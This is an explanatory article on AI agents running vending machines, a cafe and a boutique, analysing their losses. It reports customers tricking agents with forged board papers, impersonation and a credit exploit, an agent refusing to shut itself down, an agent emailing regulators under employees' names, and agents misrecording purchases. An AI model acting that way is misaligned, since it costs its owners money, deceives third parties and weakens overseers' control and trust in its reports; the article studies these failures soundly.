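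Both agents missed a legal problem when a product engineer asked Claudius to lock in a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Cash found a supplier charging between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the shop would pay the difference if they cost more than $0.65 or collect it if they cost less. At either end of the supplier's range, one side would have owed the other $60. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that Anthropic said bans contracts of this kind. The compulsory checks covered price and delivery, not the law, so they would not have caught the problem.

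Claudius treated approval from Cash, the CEO, as a safeguard, but it was a weak one if Cash approved 89% of requests. When an employee reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying, Claudius wanted to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to recruit the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed down and added that the plan would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

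Claudius also accepted false information as readily as corrections. Before Cash became CEO, Claudius held a vote on the new CEO's name. One voter said that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had told him all 164,000 Apple employees supported his suggestion, and Claudius added 164,000 votes, Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution. An employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it, then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should be CEO and announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic wrote that the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson recalled on Latent Space that the human CEO resigned the next day.

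The information that improved Claudius's prices came mostly from its own records and from websites, which customers could not edit. Customers were a less reliable source, since one correctly told Claudius about the onion law but another gave it an invented election result.

### The overnight conversations

Some mornings the staff found that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night, although the instructions Anthropic published for the first month had told Claudius to be concise. In one exchange, which Cash timed at 12 hours and 47 minutes, the agents congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence" and on doing business across four continents. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs once grouped the agents' messages by meaning and found a cluster of religious and existential ones full of sparkle emojis.

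Andon Labs reported in August that many models wrote in increasingly extravagant language the longer they talked to themselves or to other models. Exchanges between agents were usually the worst. When a customer suggested that the shop stock gym membership cards, an operations agent promised a proposal within two hours and predicted more than $500 a month at no risk. The CEO agent called this an "empire transformation".

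In a more serious case, customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs staff handled by hand, and the staff were slow to respond. The CEO agent called a single blocked task a "nuclear" payment apocalypse, although it had recorded only 30-odd minutes without a reply. It also created many useless notes and tasks in the same style. Andon Labs found that in extreme cases the sense of urgency stopped agents from using their tools efficiently. When that happens, the shop pays for the model's output while orders and restocking wait.

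Andon Labs was partly responsible for the talk of empires. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the CEO's prompt told it to build a vending empire and behave like an evil, extremely efficient boss. The prompt does not explain the spiritual turn, which also happens in conversations unrelated to shops. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), models talked to each other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began using spiritual or symbolic language within the first half of the dialogue and continued to use it. Models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba did the same.

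One experiment suggests that much of the drift comes from models responding to an ever longer record of their own words, and less from eagerness to please, where each agent agrees with the other and then goes further. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) weakened the internal pattern in the models that goes with excessive agreement, and their conversations still converged as much as before. The experiment studied conversations growing alike, not religious talk specifically.

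Neither agent gained anything from these conversations. Andon Labs saw no agent act on its talk of empire, and in months of working together no operations agent tried to overrule or bypass the CEO. In Project Vend, Anthropic mostly ended the overnight talk by using more forceful prompts, so firm instructions from the people running the experiment could change the agents' behaviour.

### Other explanations for the improvement

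Anthropic did not test the changes one at a time or keep an unaltered shop for comparison, and it acknowledged that the two phases were not clearly separated. It based its judgement that the checks helped and the CEO did not on what the staff saw. The video gives a more favourable account of Cash, crediting both the new agents and changes to their architecture with stabilising the business.

Newer models may explain a good part of the improvement. In 2026 Backlund told Latent Space that the shop was running the latest Sonnet, and that Claudius had become less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it had less need for a strict boss. Cash now looked after new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with daily requests, but they still got in each other's way. Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout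 and reported the purchase just after Cash's message. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders.

Dividing the work may also have helped. Anthropic thought Clothius succeeded partly because it had a clearly separate job, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Petersson as saying that an agent handles a single task very well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. If so, some of Claudius's first-month mistakes came from having too much to do, and Anthropic could have reduced them without giving it any new information.

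Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the discounts even if Claudius had been just as willing to grant them. Their fatigue is a weaker explanation for the better prices, because Claudius had misquoted the cost of tungsten without anyone pressing it to. Some employees turned to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price, but fewer tried anything as the months passed. To find customers who were still interested, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the first-phase and second-phase versions of the shop.

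## Office shops whose customers tried to exploit the AI

Customers had been trying to exploit Andon Labs' AI shopkeepers for months before the Journal's reporters got their machine. The company's August 2025 report covered seven office machines, which had served more than 500 people and used six language models as shopkeepers. On most days, customers at every site tried several times to fool the agent. Andon Labs welcomed this because it meant many people were testing the agents' safety.

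### Seven machines and no real profit

Combined sales were just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine and $28 per customer. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned badly and regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making a profit. They gave discounts after Andon Labs explicitly told them not to, quoted over-optimistic prices for special orders and sometimes invented tools or documents to satisfy a customer. One agent set up its own board of directors and appointed a customer it trusted as chairman.

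The forbidden discounts are hard to blame on missing information, since an agent told not to give discounts needs no other information to refuse them.

The shops' sales figures don't reflect the considerable work Andon Labs put into them. Its staff read almost every customer conversation, other language models scanned the rest of the agents' output, and each agent received a scheduled daily message telling it to reflect on its goals. If the shops had made a 20% margin on their sales, as on the $3.00 snack in the earlier examples, they would have earned $2,800 in total. Monitoring seven shops would soon have cost more than that.

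### The Happy Hour

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 tried to raise sales with a Happy Hour, when everything cost $1, including special orders it would have to buy in. A customer had persuaded it to put scores out of ten for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs judged that it was working harder for high scores than for profit.

A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark saw nothing in stock that he liked and asked to buy store credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

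Another customer, Ben, then offered $1,000 for a thousand of these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben asked it to recalculate, and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit, so he apparently handed over no money. After deducting $13 for his other orders, the agent put his balance at $48,987.

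Andon Labs described this as a direct loss of $49,000. But credit costs a shop nothing until the customer spends it, and then it costs only what the shop paid for the goods. If a customer spends credit *K* on items that sell for *p* and cost the shop *c*, the shop pays

*K* × *c* / *p*

If Ben spent his whole balance on the snack that costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3.00, it would cost the shop about $39,200. The credit costs the shop more when selling prices are lower. During the Happy Hour, when everything was priced at $1, Ben could have exchanged his credit for 48,987 items of any kind.

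When a customer named Adam asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup truck, was on the menu, the agent added one to his order for $1. The order already included three tungsten cubes for $3.

Then someone asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense, and the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It put the cost of the goods at about $493,345, against revenue of $40, and said it had about $1,001 in its account. It also reported that Ben's $1,000 was keeping the shop from bankruptcy, although he seems to have paid with the shop's own credit. It listed high trust ratings among the results of the Happy Hour, but it had been writing those ratings itself. The agent could evidently add up its costs, at least roughly, but it had not done so before promising the goods.

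### Losses agreed and losses suffered

By its own figures, the agent had agreed to lose $493,305, about 35 times the total sales of all seven machines. It then cancelled the Happy Hour orders, so the shop lost much less. Andon Labs did not publish the final loss or say whether the agent also cancelled Ben's credit.

An agreed loss is the cost of everything the agent has promised, minus what customers have promised to pay. A suffered loss is what the owner loses once the deals have gone through, fallen through or been reversed. The two are easily confused in headlines about AI shopkeepers.

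The agreed loss was far more than the owner stood to lose in the Happy Hour. At $1 or more per item, $40 of revenue covers at most 40 items, which must have cost over $12,000 each on average. Nobody seriously orders such things from an office vending machine, so a few joke orders probably made up nearly all of the total. The shop had $1,001 in its account, so it could not have bought the items or lost more cash than that unless a supplier had let it pay later.

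The agreed loss is still useful for judging the agent, because it shows what the agent would have done with more money. An agent with the same judgement and a company credit card could turn far more of its promises into purchases. Cancelling orders would also be harder in other shops, because a customer who had paid for something they needed might insist on getting it, whereas colleagues playing a joke had little reason to object.

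In another of Andon Labs' shops, someone posed as a member of the company's staff and persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. A human still had to approve the final purchase, so nobody bought any and the owner lost nothing. In another case, a customer pretended to have a $1 million budget for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's language-processing algorithms, and an agent wrote an email asking the university to license them for resale. A human check stopped the email.

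Andon Labs took some of the blame for the MacBooks, because the way it had connected the agent to Slack made the impostor hard to detect. The agent was still responsible for accepting the price. A competent manager with the same tools would also have seen what looked like a message from his boss, but he would probably have found the price strange enough to call and ask.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

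The Journal's machine arrived in mid-November 2025, according to *Incident 1313* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. Wilkins reported in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that Claudius started with $1,000 and the trial lasted three weeks. At first a human had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time on its own.

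At first, Claudius told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Another employee convinced it that charging for goods broke the newspaper's rules, and its prices soon fell to zero. Others talked it into ordering bottles of wine, a live fish and the PlayStation.

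A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, and Claudius could spend only $80 without approval, so a person must have approved the order unless the limit failed. Backlund had said that reviewers at Andon Labs were lenient, and anyone reviewing orders in an experiment has a reason to let odd ones through. The newsroom's losses therefore probably came from lenient reviewing as well as Claudius's judgement, and a stricter owner could have avoided some of them.

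The newsroom then got the version of the shop with a CEO, Seymour Cash, which ended the free promotion and announced that it would wait for sales. Long replied with forged documents in which the company's board suspended Cash's powers and halted all for-profit sales. Cash resisted for a while, then accepted them, and everything was free again.

Cash did better than Claudius had alone, because it noticed the giveaway and stopped it. Long had persuaded Claudius by argument, but to get past Cash she had to invent a board with authority over it and produce paperwork. Adding Cash made the shop harder to exploit but didn't change how the trial ended. In Anthropic's first shop, the agent could ask Andon Labs questions for free. If Cash had the same option, it could have asked whether the board's decision was real.

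The comparison between the two versions is rough. The same reporters tested both, so when Cash started they had already learned from Claudius what worked. Cash also took over a shop that was already giving its stock away. Wilkins gives one result for the whole trial, so readers can't tell how much of the loss came under each version.

Accounts of that result differ. The Journal wrote in its headline, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the machine lost "hundreds of dollars". The database's summary of the newspaper's reporting put the losses above the initial $1,000 budget. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, wrote that Claudius ended more than $1,000 in the red, while Wilkins wrote that it was about $1,000 in debt.

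A literal debt of $1,000 would mean a total loss of about $2,000, because the shop would have used up its opening $1,000 first. A loss of a little over $1,000 fits the evidence better. It exceeds the budget and matches Toohey's account, and a headline could loosely call it hundreds of dollars. Wilkins may have read "in the red" as meaning debt.

A loss of $1,000 in three weeks is about $330 a week, roughly eight times Claudius's average weekly loss in its first month at Anthropic.

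Logan Graham, the head of the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, nevertheless called the trial "enormous progress". The evidence better supports Anthropic's narrower claim about the second phase as a whole, which was that Claudius had become much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but that its eagerness to please still made it an easy target for people who set out to exploit it.

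### Does gullibility count as incompetence?

In all of these cases the customers acted for their own benefit or amusement, and the agent gained nothing. Whether the resulting loss counts as an incompetence loss depends on what an owner can expect of a manager whose customers are trying to cheat him.

Customers want lower prices and owners want higher ones, so part of a manager's job is to hold out for the owner. A manager who can't do this is bad at the job, however greedy the customers are. By this reasoning, an agent's losses through gullibility are incompetence losses, because the greed is the customer's and not the agent's. The AI Incident Database also classifies the newsroom trial as a lack of capability or robustness and marks the harm as unintentional, but this adds little support because software assigned the labels.

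Some of the money lost to a trick is not an agency loss, because a competent manager would sometimes fall for it too. Suppose a fraud would cost a good manager $50 before he noticed it, and it costs the AI agent $1,000. The agency loss is $950, and the other $50 is a cost of trading with dishonest people. The distinction matters more for the forged board papers than for the free-for-all. A good human manager might have obeyed a convincing letter for an afternoon, but it is hard to imagine one giving away all his stock because a customer argued for it at length.

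The forged papers and the free-for-all also involved different mistakes. Cash had a false belief about who was in charge, and it would have been right to obey the documents if they had been genuine. A way of checking documents would have prevented this mistake. Claudius, however, knew that the free-for-all would bring in no money, since it advertised the event that way. Its mistake was more like that of a manager who can't say no to a pleading customer, and a checkout that blocks sales below cost would have stopped it.

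The Happy Hour agent is the hardest case to classify, because Andon Labs thought it was pursuing its trust and business scores instead of profit. The scores were unlike the tips a bartender earns by pouring free drinks at the owner's expense, because the agent wrote the scores itself and could have awarded a ten without selling anything. It was using them only because a customer had asked for them. The simplest explanation is that it did what customers told it, as Claudius did when Anthropic's staff persuaded it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off.

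The agent also told Andon Labs about the losses, sending the owner an estimate of nearly half a million dollars in costs and asking whether it should revise the orders. Someone cheating his employer would be unlikely to do that. Hiding the costs or continuing to chase high scores after the Happy Hour ended would have looked more like self-interest, but Andon Labs reported neither.

### From staged attacks to ordinary trade

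Few shops have customers who spend their working hours trying to trick the shopkeeper, and Andon Labs acknowledged that relying on them may "sacrifice some realism". It thought the trade-off was right at the time but said it might move to less hostile settings if models improved and began to detect how unusual their situation was.

What a shop can expect to lose to tricks over a month is roughly

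*n* × *q* × *l*

where *n* is the number of attempts, *q* is the share that succeed and *l* is the average loss from a successful one. To take invented figures, suppose 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $100. An office of AI researchers that makes 60 attempts a month would cost the shop $300, and an ordinary office that makes two would cost it $10. The agent is equally gullible in both. The newsroom's loss of $330 a week therefore says little about what an ordinary office would lose, although the fact that the tricks worked says something about the agent.

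The success rate also depends on how hard customers try. Claudius turned down the PlayStation at first and gave in only after the channel had filled with journalists, and few people would send 140 messages to get a free packet of crisps. Customers may also adapt to the agent. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, was harder to manipulate than Claude in the real shops. He suspected, though he had no figures, that xAI's staff tried more sophisticated tricks as a result, while customers of the Claude shop tended to treat it as a pet or mascot. If he is right, the number of successful tricks at each office would make the more robust model look worse than it is.

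A shop with fewer hostile customers can still lose a lot to one determined person if it makes its decisions in a shared channel, as when Long's free-for-all made the stock free for the whole newsroom. Most of the testers were playing, whereas a real fraudster would keep quiet about a trick that worked and might use it repeatedly, for amounts small enough that a human reviewer would approve them. A friendlier setting may also be hard to find. Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund had wanted an office for their first real machine partly because they expected people to vandalise one in a public place.

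A later trial suggests that agents can become harder to fool and still run into trouble. In June 2026, Lichtenberg reported on Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to obtain essentials for people attending a Fortune conference in Arizona. About 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to supply firearms or marijuana, although marijuana is legal in Arizona. It also rejected a letter that one editor had used Claude to forge on the hotel's letterhead, which named senior Fortune staff and claimed official approval for the request. Forged documents had fooled Cash about six months earlier, but the forgeries and agents differed, so this is only a hint of progress.

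One staff member asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Petersson joked that this might show an instinct for self-preservation. A more ordinary explanation is that a shopkeeper who closed whenever a customer told him to would be failing his employer. The refusal would be more worrying if the request had come from Andon Labs.

Vendo struggled most with the volume of work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it had not. It then rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time. No forged letter or clever argument caused these mistakes, and an ordinary shop could put the same load on an agent on a busy day.

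## AI-run businesses open to the public

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each run by an AI agent. Unlike an office fridge, which has customers a few steps away and few costs beyond its stock, these businesses had to pay rent, manage human staff and sell to strangers. Both lost money. The agents made many mistakes, but a new shop can fail without any, so a good human manager might have had some of the same losses.

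### The Stockholm café

Mona, the agent in charge of the café, ran on Google's Gemini. According to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), it had a budget of about $21,000 and instructions to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the practical details itself. Baristas made the coffee and took instructions from Mona over Slack.

Mona handled most of the preparations well. It turned the lease into a prioritised task list, set up electricity and internet, and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, Lichtenberg reported. Mona also found some unusual income, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A customer who wanted to give away free coffee paid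 $952 for 300 codes, or about $3.17 each, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. However, Mona emailed city regulators in the names of two employees. This was dishonest, but the owner would lose money from it only if the city penalised the café.

Mona was much worse at buying supplies. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, according to the Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak displayed the surplus as a "wall of shame". Euronews (2026) reported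 that it included ten litres of oil and nine litres of coconut milk.

At the same time, the café ran short of things it sold every day. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The agent missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and paid for expensive emergency deliveries from a grocery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

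The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks. By early May it had made a little over $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped this was mostly startup spending, and the figures partly support that. Mona's early tasks included paying a $13,000 deposit, probably on the premises. If the deposit came out of the budget, Mona had used only about $3,000 of the budget on everything else, or nearly $9,000 if it had also spent the sales revenue. A business normally gets a deposit back when its lease ends, so most of the $16,000 may not have been a loss.

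The café was still unprofitable seven months after it opened, which start-up costs can't explain. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported on 12 November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the charge for Mona's tokens, the fragments of text by which companies price the use of a model, matched or exceeded the day's revenue. The café had taken about $330 a day in its first two weeks. Ten purchases would have to average $33 each to bring in as much, which is high for a café.

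### Forgotten orders

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona's limited context window caused the surplus. Messages from baristas, suppliers and customers would push an earlier glove order out of the window. The next time Mona considered whether the café needed gloves, it would find no sign of having bought any and order more.

Suppose Mona buys an item whenever it can see no earlier order for it. The number of orders it places where one would have been enough is then roughly

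*T* / *w*

where *T* is how many days one order would last and *w* is how many days of history fit in the context window. If a box of gloves lasts 100 days and the window holds ten, Mona buys ten boxes in the time it takes to use up one. A loaf of bread lasts a day or two, so forgetting last week's bread order does no harm. Forgetting should therefore cause surpluses mainly of things that a café uses slowly, such as gloves, napkins and first-aid kits, and those are just what Mona bought too many of.

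Forgetting explains other purchases less well. Mona bought the canned tomatoes because fresh ones were going off, and it bought the eggs without considering how the kitchen would cook them. Better memory would not have prevented either mistake unless Mona had already learned what the kitchen could do. Forgetting could explain the ten orders of disposables only if less than two days of history filled the context window. That is possible for an agent that exchanges messages around the clock, but Mona may not have thought to combine the orders. It could have missed the wholesaler's deadlines through either forgetting or poor planning.

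Even a forgetful human manager would notice 3,000 gloves in the storeroom. Mona could not see the shelves, though it could ask the baristas. Requiring it to check a stock list before every order would probably have prevented many of the repeat orders, just as showing Claudius its costs helped to prevent sales below cost. If Mona had no such list, Andon Labs shares the blame. Hanna Petersson was guessing at the cause of the repeat orders, and simulations are a better place to test that guess.

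### Andon Market

The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April on a well-off shopping street. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose mission was to turn a profit. Luna found painters, commissioned a mural, designed a smiley-face logo, chose the stock and hired staff at $22 to $24 an hour. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna told a television station that it could make a profit in three months, but the founders thought this was unlikely.

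The shop sold an odd mixture of goods. A New York Times reporter found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), The Star's republication of the article. Some logos on the shop's clothes and mugs had misprinted as plain circles. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. A visitor from Axios, in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), thought it looked like any other boutique with "mediocre home decor".

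Luna's prices were high, whereas Claudius had made the mistake of charging too little. A mug cost $28, a handful of pistachios $14 and a bar of soap $10. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, an article on the German technology site ComputerBase, that in September Luna was asking $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, although the label underneath gave the usual price as $25.

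Charging $48 for a book that usually sells for $25 may have made sense. Suppose the book cost the shop $15. The shop would then earn $10 a copy at $25 and $33 a copy at $48, so the higher price is more profitable as long as the shop sells at least 31 copies for every 100 it would have sold at $25. Luna ordered a good part of its stock from Amazon, and if it paid close to $25 there, selling at the usual price would have earned nothing. In that case its mistake was buying the book from a retailer when a book wholesaler would have charged less.

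At first the shop had no price tags, and customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices. The Star reported that the founders chose this to make people interact with the agent, while Schäfer said it was Luna's idea. If the founders chose it, any customers it drove away were lost because of the experiment's design, not Luna's management. The employees eventually overrode the arrangement and labelled the goods themselves.

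Other mistakes were clearly Luna's. It got the staff schedule so wrong in April that the shop closed for three days. By September it had still not obtained permits for an awning and a sign, which an employee said a human would have done long before. But it also began to sell tea, ceramics and children's books from local makers, and the shop hosted craft evenings. Luna had also agreed to sell some goods on consignment, where the shop pays the artist only once an item sells. This suits a shop with few customers because unsold goods cost it nothing.

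### The accounts of Andon Market

Anyone can follow the shop's finances on a small screen inside it or on Andon Labs' website, which also lists the models and prompts. In its first weeks the shop lost $13,000. After about four months it had just under $62,000 of its original $100,000, Schäfer reported. It had sold 800 items, six to seven a day, for around $25,000, or about $31 each. Running the model had cost about $26,000 and four months' rent comes to $30,000, each more than the shop's total sales.

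The published balance probably understates the loss. If the shop's takings went into the account, a fall of $38,000 means about $63,000 went out. Rent and the model account for $56,000 of that, leaving $7,000 for stock, decorating and wages. One full-time employee at $22 an hour would have earned about $15,000 over the same period, and the shop had three. Unless the landlord charged less than the reported rent, Andon Labs must have paid some of these bills from other funds. It most likely paid the wages this way, because it formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

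### A worker late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed an employee for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026). Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but had taken no further action because it had lost track of an attendance policy it had written.

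Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna then hurried to find a replacement and recommended a candidate who had missed their first interview and might not have been qualified, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026).

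Forgetting the policy may not be the whole explanation. Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna had written in *On Running a Real Business* that it could technically fire people but would work with them first if their performance became a problem. It also remembered the lateness well enough to keep issuing warnings, so it had most of the information it needed even without the handbook. Luna may have been lenient with its staff, as Claudius was with customers. The reminder doesn't show whether forgetting was the cause, because Andon Labs supplied the missing rule and strongly hinted at the answer in the same message.

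Andon Labs wrote that the lateness left the shop closed for hours and lost it sales. The loss was probably small. The shop took in about $205 a day, or $26 an hour if it opened for eight hours. If the worker had been two hours late all 17 times, the shop would have missed about $870 in sales, and less in profit. Unreliable opening hours may also have put off some customers for good, which is harder to estimate.

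The owner delegated to Luna, and Luna delegated to the human worker. Luna once withdrew its approval for the worker to buy snacks with the company card, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, it told the worker to "STOP" because leaving would have left the shop unattended. If anyone was putting their own convenience first, it was the worker, like the corner-shop manager who took home wine. Luna supervised the worker poorly but gained nothing from the worker's absences.

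### Dividing the losses

A shop's loss has two parts:

total loss = ordinary business loss + agency loss

The ordinary business loss is what a competent, loyal manager would have lost at the same site. The café and the boutique lost money to ordering errors, start-up costs, weak demand and the cost of running the model, and agency loss makes up a different share of each.

Ordering errors are almost entirely agency loss, but they cost much less than the publicity about them suggests. If gloves cost 5 cents each and napkins 2 cents, Mona's 3,000 gloves and 6,000 napkins came to $270. Doubling that to cover the eggs, tomatoes and other odd purchases, and adding $106 in wasted delivery fees, gives about $650, or 4% of the $16,000 Mona had used up by May. The café would also eventually use many of the gloves and napkins. The missed bread orders may have cost more, since each one meant either paying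 for an emergency delivery or losing a day's sandwich sales.

Start-up costs are mostly ordinary, since any manager would have had to pay the deposit, register the business, paint the walls and buy the initial stock. These costs include agency loss only where the agent overpaid or bought something a sensible manager would not have bought, such as 1,000 toilet seat covers for one bathroom.

The cost of running the model is best seen as the manager's wage. Luna cost about $6,500 a month, while its best-paid employee would earn about $4,200 a month for full-time work at $24 an hour. A human manager might well have cost as much as Luna. Part of the bill could still be agency loss, if the agent spent money on pointless messages as Claudius and Cash did overnight. But Andon Labs chose some of that expense by prompting Luna to work proactively around the clock. Anthropic and Google, which sell the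 models, earn more when an agent runs up a bigger bill, but nothing in the accounts of Luna's or Mona's business suggests that either agent wasted tokens for their benefit.

It is hardest to tell how much the agents were to blame for weak demand. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes that Stockholm's coffee trade is competitive, and iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes an early visit to Andon Market that found few customers and two employees with apparently nothing to do. Even a good manager can't control how busy a street is, but the agents also reduced demand by running out of sandwiches, closing for three days and failing to put up a sign.

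The result of this rough calculation for Andon Market depends heavily on how much a good manager could have sold. The sales, rent and model cost below are reported figures, converted to monthly amounts. The rest are assumptions: goods cost the shop half their selling price, one assistant at a time staffs the shop for 56 hours a week at $22 an hour, and a human manager earns as much as the model costs and sells twice as much as Luna.

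| Per month | Luna | Competent human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $6,250 | $12,500 |
| Profit on goods sold | $3,125 | $6,250 |
| Rent | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Shop assistants | $5,300 | $5,300 |
| Model cost or manager's pay | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Loss | $16,175 | $13,050 |

On these figures the human manager loses $13,050 a month and Luna loses $3,125 more, so agency loss makes up about a fifth of Luna's total loss. A manager who could sell four times as much as Luna would lose only $6,800, which would raise agency loss to well over half of Luna's total. To break even, the manager would need sales of about $38,600 a month, six times Luna's. A talented retailer might manage that on a wealthy shopping street, but an average newcomer would be unlikely to.

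The human manager would also attract less attention than an AI shopkeeper like Luna. Reporters, tourists and people from the technology industry came to see Andon Market, and the customer who bought 300 coffees from Mona might not have approached an ordinary café. Luna wrote that curiosity would bring people in once but would not sustain a three-year lease. The café's few purchases in November fit that prediction. If novelty brought in much of the early business, a human manager would have started with fewer customers, and the agency loss would be smaller.

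Andon Labs said it opened these businesses to learn what happens when an AI employs people, while Barmann thought the shop's only clear purpose was to market the company. An owner with either aim may be content to lose $13,000 in a few weeks and keep a failing shop open long after an ordinary owner would have closed it. The losses after that point result from the owner's decision, even if the agent's mistakes made them larger.

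Lukas Petersson told Fortune in June that AI does better the simpler the business is. He did not think humans could run a vending machine much better than an agent does, but he put a retailer like Walmart about two years away. He described cafés and shops as messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. He has an obvious interest in being optimistic about AI-run companies, and the sites differ in fixed costs as well as tasks. A vending machine that sells seven items a day may still make a small profit, but a boutique on Union Street that sells as few cannot pay its rent, whether a person or an AI runs it.

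## Vending-Bench: why simulated shopkeepers stopped working

Andon Labs simulated a vending machine before it ran any real ones. Petersson (2026) recalled in a conference talk that running a whole business seemed too ambitious for AI models in 2024, so he and Backlund chose a very simple one. In February 2025, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reported the results of five runs per model. A few weeks later, Claudius began selling from a real fridge, in a trial that Anthropic described as the logical next step.

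### How the simulation worked

The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine, which had twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. It had to complete a series of steps to sell anything.

1. It searched the web for popular products and for wholesalers near its address.
2. It emailed a wholesaler to ask what was available. The next day it received a reply, which OpenAI's model GPT-4o had written using facts about the real company.
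3. It ordered by email, giving the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number to charge.
4. The goods reached its storage a few days later, and an email announced that they had arrived.
5. It told a sub-agent, a second AI agent standing in for a human worker, to move the goods from storage into the machine.

The sub-agent also set prices and collected the cash. None of these jobs is difficult, but the agent had to repeat them for months of simulated time. Each tool use moved the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, except for one tool that skipped to the next morning, when the agent learned what had sold.

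At each step the model could see the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time.

The score was the agent's final net worth, meaning its cash, any money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. An agent that left the machine empty could pay the daily fee for 250 days from its starting $500, and would have $300 left after 100 days.

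### One day's sales

GPT-4o also invented the customers' tastes. For each product it chose a reference price, the base sales at that price and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Backlund and Petersson describe the rest of the calculation in words. Its plainest form as a formula is

units sold = *B* × (1 + *e* × (*p* − *r*) / *r*) × *D* × *M* × *W* × *V* + noise

where *B* is base sales, *e* is the elasticity (a negative number), *p* is the agent's price and *r* is the reference price. *D*, *M* and *W* adjust for the day of the week, the month and the weather. *V* rewards a good variety of products and penalises having too many, by up to half. The program then rounds the result and limits it to the number of items in the machine.

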